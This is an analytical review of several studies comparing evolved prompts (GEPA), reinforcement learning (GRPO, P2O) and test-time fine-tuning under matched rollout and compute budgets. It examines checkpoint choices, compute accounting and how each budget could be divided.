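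The quality of the GRPO run is harder to judge. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for the learning rate and two other settings, and accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. The weights changed only 25 times in the whole run if that means 20 of the 500 training steps, or 1,200 times if it means 20 single rollouts. On HotpotQA and HoVer there were only 150 training questions, so 24,000 rollouts in groups of 12 made about 13 passes over the data. A check with full fine-tuning, on a simplified HoVer task, left a similar gap.

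With a few hundred labelled questions and detailed feedback, GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's performance on multi-step search tasks more than this GRPO configuration did with at least 3.4 times as many rollouts. The comparison doesn't show how well a longer or better-tuned training run would have done.

### Longer reinforcement-learning runs

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same base model, found that reinforcement learning performed much better than prompt search. The tasks were HoVer-hard, a difficult version of HoVer, and CodeIO, in which the model predicts a program's output. The study also tested two ways of combining prompt search with training.

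| Approach | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.6% | 22.8% |
| GEPA alone | 10.1% | 30.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning interleaved | 22.9% | 43.7% |

The HoVer-hard scores come from each method's best checkpoint and the CodeIO scores from training step 1,100.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Each training step used 256 rollouts, so 1,100 steps used 281,600 rollouts, almost 12 times as many as GRPO had in the earlier study. GEPA alone had a single search. The method with more rollouts won here, whereas the one with fewer won in the study by Agrawal and colleagues. Both results are possible if prompt search improves quickly and then levels off while training improves slowly for much longer. The tasks and training recipes also differ,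 so an evaluator would need to plot both methods' performance against rollouts on the same task to confirm this explanation.

Nor is it an independent replication, because Lakshya Agrawal is a lead author of both papers.

### Prompt search before, during and after training

In the interleaved method, GEPA runs after every six training steps and evolves several prompts for the current model. On HoVer-hard and CodeIO, it keeps eight prompts. The model then attempts each problem once with each prompt, and reinforcement learning compares all eight attempts. Training therefore reinforces the attempts that worked, whether they succeeded because of the prompt or by chance.

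Tiwari and colleagues tested on HoVer-hard whether the interleaved method's advantage over a single GEPA run before training comes simply from more prompt search. They gave the initial search as many GEPA rollouts as the interleaved method used over 300 training steps (about 123 per step, or roughly 37,000 in total). They then trained as usual with the resulting prompt held fixed.

After 300 steps, the model with the standard initial search scored 18.7%, the model with the larger search scored 18.5%, and the interleaved method reached 22.9%. Because the larger search didn't improve the score, the amount of prompt search does not explain the interleaved method's lead. The timing of the search is a better explanation, because a prompt that suits the original model may not suit it after 200 steps of training.

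However, the 22.9% is from a best checkpoint, while the other two scores are from the end of the run. The best checkpoint for the standard initial search scored 19.3%, which reduces the gap from 4.2 points to 3.6. The paper also reports 21.9% in one experiment and 22.9% in another for what appear to be the same interleaved settings. If they are the same, chance alone can change a score by about one point, roughly a quarter of the gap.

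Searching for a prompt after training did better than searching before it. In a separate evaluation on 221 test problems, reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4%, adding a GEPA search afterwards raised this to 19.3%, and the interleaved method scored 21.2%. The difference between the interleaved method and searching afterwards is about four problems. An evaluator who already has a trained model can get more than half of the gain from interleaving by running a prompt search at the end.

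Comparing the interleaved method with reinforcement learning alone at equal numbers of steps favors the interleaved method, because GEPA adds 48% more rollouts per step on HoVer-hard. Tiwari and colleagues also counted the rollouts each method needed to reach reinforcement learning's best accuracy. Including GEPA's rollouts, the interleaved method needed 51% fewer on HoVer-hard and CodeIO and 16% fewer in mathematics. This is the fairest evidence for the method, although it excludes one to three calls per step to GPT-5.2, the commercial model that rewrote the prompts. Those calls cost less than $10 per training run.

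The paper's fitted curves are weaker evidence. On HoVer-hard, they level off at 25.0% for the interleaved method and 17.3% for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning reached 19.7% at its best checkpoint, so the fitted gap of 7.7 points is probably too large.

### What the step times include

Elapsed time also complicates the comparison. For HoVer-hard, Tiwari and colleagues report about 60 seconds per step for reinforcement learning and 100 for the interleaved method. The interleaved method's time falls to 47 seconds when training reuses rollouts that GEPA has already generated. Reuse is possible because GEPA uses the current model to test its prompts on problems from the upcoming training batches. By step 300, about 17,000 of the 77,000 training rollouts had been reused from GEPA, with no visible loss of accuracy.

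The figures implying that the interleaved method is faster per step than plain training look doubtful, because reusing 22% of the rollouts should not cut the time by more than half. Elsewhere the paper reports that reuse cuts the time from 66 seconds to 47, a more plausible 29% reduction. It also notes that the 47 seconds cover only the training loop.

One explanation is that the 100 seconds include GEPA's own search and the 66 do not. In that case, the search takes about 34 seconds per step, and a full step with reuse takes about 81 seconds, compared with 60 for plain training. The interleaved method would still match reinforcement learning's best score in less than half the time, because it needs only a third as many steps.

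The time saving is smaller on CodeIO, where each step took 163 seconds with plain training and 329 seconds with the interleaved method without reuse. The interleaved method needed a third as many steps, but each took twice as long, so it saved about a third of the time. In mathematics, the number of steps fell only 1.4-fold, so the time saving would disappear if each step took over 40% longer, even though the method would still use fewer rollouts.

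### P2O and where equal rollouts go

GRPO cannot learn from a question when every attempt at it fails. *P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt search to address this. After each pass through the training data, the method marks a question as hard if at most one of six attempts succeeded. GEPA then evolves extra instructions for the hard questions. In the next pass, the model attempts those questions with the instructions, but it is trained as if it had answered without them, so the finished model needs no special prompt.

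The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematics problems from either DeepMath or DeepScaler. GEPA was limited to 10,000 rollouts per pass, or two per problem. P2O used another six rollouts per problem for training, which brought its total to eight, the same as a GRPO run with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Rollouts per problem, per pass | Trained on DeepMath | Trained on DeepScaler |
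|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 6 | 54.8% | 60.5% |
| GRPO | 8 | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| GRPO | 12 | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| P2O, instructions by the original model | 8 | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| P2O, instructions by Kimi-K2 | 8 | 58.5% | 64.0% |

At eight rollouts, P2O's better version led GRPO by 8.1 and 8.3 points. The paper's main text instead reports leads of 8.2 and 4.2 points over GRPO with six rollouts. On DeepScaler, GRPO scored higher with six rollouts than with the matched eight, so 4.2 points is the safer estimate of P2O's advantage there. The rest of the 8.3-point lead comes from GRPO getting worse with more compute, which an evaluator should not credit to P2O.

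That drop from 60.5% to 56.4% also suggests that scores vary a lot between runs. Still, P2O beat six-rollout GRPO by 3.9 to 8.2 points in all six combinations of model size and dataset that Lu and colleagues tried, which is unlikely to be due to chance. P2O had more rollouts than GRPO in each comparison, but the results for GRPO with 8 and 12 rollouts suggest that extra rollouts alone would not have closed the gap.

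GRPO and P2O used the same number of rollouts but different amounts of compute. GRPO generates and trains on all eight rollouts, at about 8*N* FLOPs per token. P2O does this for six and only generates the other two, at 2*N*. If all rollouts are equally long, the totals are 64*N* for GRPO and 52*N* for P2O, so P2O used about 19% less compute. P2O's instructions add some text to process, which would narrow the difference.

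The mechanism probably works, though one test of it is biased. Lu and colleagues took 559 hard problems that the model had failed in all six plain attempts. With the evolved instructions, the model solved 202 of them at least once in six tries. It would also have solved some of those with six more plain attempts, because the researchers selected the problems for their failures. Across all 1,980 hard problems, where this selection doesn't apply, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 53.0%.

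Another baseline used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a teacher model, Kimi-K2, which wrote two solutions per problem. The fine-tuned model averaged 50.1% with DeepMath and 47.9% with DeepScaler. Lu and colleagues call this baseline compute-matched, but writing the solutions took about 14 million teacher tokens, while Kimi-K2's work on instructions for P2O took fewer than 0.5 million. The baseline scored lower than P2O despite using at least 28 times as many teacher tokens.

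But P2O used more compute on the student's side. Its ten passes come to 400,000 rollouts, while the supervised run had at most 10,000 solutions to imitate. The result shows that a small amount of teacher help can be very effective when combined with extensive reinforcement learning. It is weak evidence that distillation is a poor use of a fixed total budget.

In a variant of the experiment, the instructions that worked better as prompts led to worse training results. Kimi-K2's instructions raised average accuracy on held-out hard problems to 24.4%, compared with 16.2% for instructions written by the original model, but the model trained with Kimi-K2's instructions finished 6.3 points lower. Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger instructions produced reasoning too far from what the small model could do unaided.

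### Examples in the prompt or a few training steps

*Meta-Adaptive Prompt Distillation for Few-Shot Visual Question Answering* (Gupta, Storkey and Lapata, 2025) is the only one of the four studies that does not involve GEPA. It compared two ways of using a handful of labelled examples to help a model answer questions about images. In-context learning, or few-shot prompting, puts the examples in the prompt, while test-time fine-tuning trains the model on them for a few steps before it answers. At equal FLOPs, in-context learning did better at low budgets and fine-tuning did better at higher ones.

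The model joins an image encoder to the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning leaves the language model's weights frozen and changes about 24 million parameters in the part that connects the two, including a set of soft prompts. These parameters come before the language model, so training must still backpropagate through all of its layers, and takes about 4*N* FLOPs per token.

A rough calculation shows how the comparison depends on the number of questions and on caching. Suppose fine-tuning makes ten passes over five examples. Each pass takes twice as much arithmetic as reading the examples once in a prompt, so fine-tuning uses as much as 20 such readings. For a single question, prompting therefore uses far less arithmetic. If the examples have to be read again for every question, the two methods have used the same amount after 20 questions. If the system caches the examples, prompting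 keeps most of its advantage.

The FLOPs comparison counts adaptation to a new task but leaves out the long training that came before it. Gupta and colleagues first trained the connecting part on a large set of captioned images, then on many small practice tasks chosen to make it quick to adapt. The practice tasks improved results by 7.7% over other methods that train only a few parameters. Someone who starts with an ordinary model would have to do the same training or accept weaker fine-tuning.

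In-context learning was also at a disadvantage because small models often benefit little from additional image examples, and sometimes get worse. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the images with text for another 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples. Their method's reported overall advantage of 21.2% over in-context learning may therefore be smaller for a larger model, or for tasks without images. The result best supports the claim that, for small image models already trained to adapt, a few training steps are a better use of the examples than in-context learning when there is enough compute for them.

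### Rivals or parts of one system

Prompting tends to do well when the budget is small. GEPA found useful prompts within a few thousand rollouts, and in-context learning performed best at low FLOPs. Weight updates did better with long training runs, and also in mathematics. When Tiwari and colleagues separated the contributions of prompts and weights in their mathematics experiment, the trained weights accounted for almost all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2%. GRPO's only win over GEPA was also in mathematics.

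The studies conflict on whether reinforcement learning or prompt evolution is stronger alone, and none settles the question. Reinforcement learning did worse than GEPA in Agrawal and colleagues' study despite getting more rollouts, but did better in Tiwari and colleagues' study, where it got many more. Lu and colleagues, a separate group, did not test evolved prompts as an alternative to training in their P2O study.

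Combining the methods worked in both studies that tried it, which makes a contest between them look like the wrong question for many systems. An evaluator with a fixed budget can instead ask how to divide it. Tiwari and colleagues varied how often GEPA ran during training on HoVer-hard. Running it every six steps gave 22.9%, and running it every 48 steps gave 20.4%. GEPA's share of all rollouts fell from 41.6% to 6.0%. (The paper's table of costs implies about 32% for the more frequent setting.)

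These runs had the same number of training steps, but the run with frequent searches used about 61% more rollouts, based on the shares given in the paper. That many extra rollouts could have been used for further training in the other run. The experiment therefore doesn't show the best way to divide a fixed budget. Finding it would require holding total rollouts constant while varying GEPA's share.

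Comparing fine-tuning with prompting still matters when only one of them is available. A customer of a closed model may be able to change the prompt but not the weights, and someone running a small model at high volume may not want a long prompt on every query. Of the two combined methods, P2O produces a model that answers questions without an added prompt, while the interleaved method's model needs its evolved prompt, which can run to several hundred words.

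The interleaved model performs much worse without its evolved prompt. On CodeIO, at step 650, it scored 43.1% with its own prompt and 25.1% without any evolved prompt, while a model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1%. An evaluator who tested both models with a standard prompt would have underestimated the interleaved model by 18 points and wrongly ranked it below the other.

None of the four studies compares fine-tuning with building a better scaffold. Agrawal and colleagues kept the surrounding program the same for GEPA and GRPO, and Tiwari and colleagues left evolving tools and agent software to future work. An evaluator therefore can't use the four studies to determine whether a week spent on an agent's tools would achieve more than a week spent on training.
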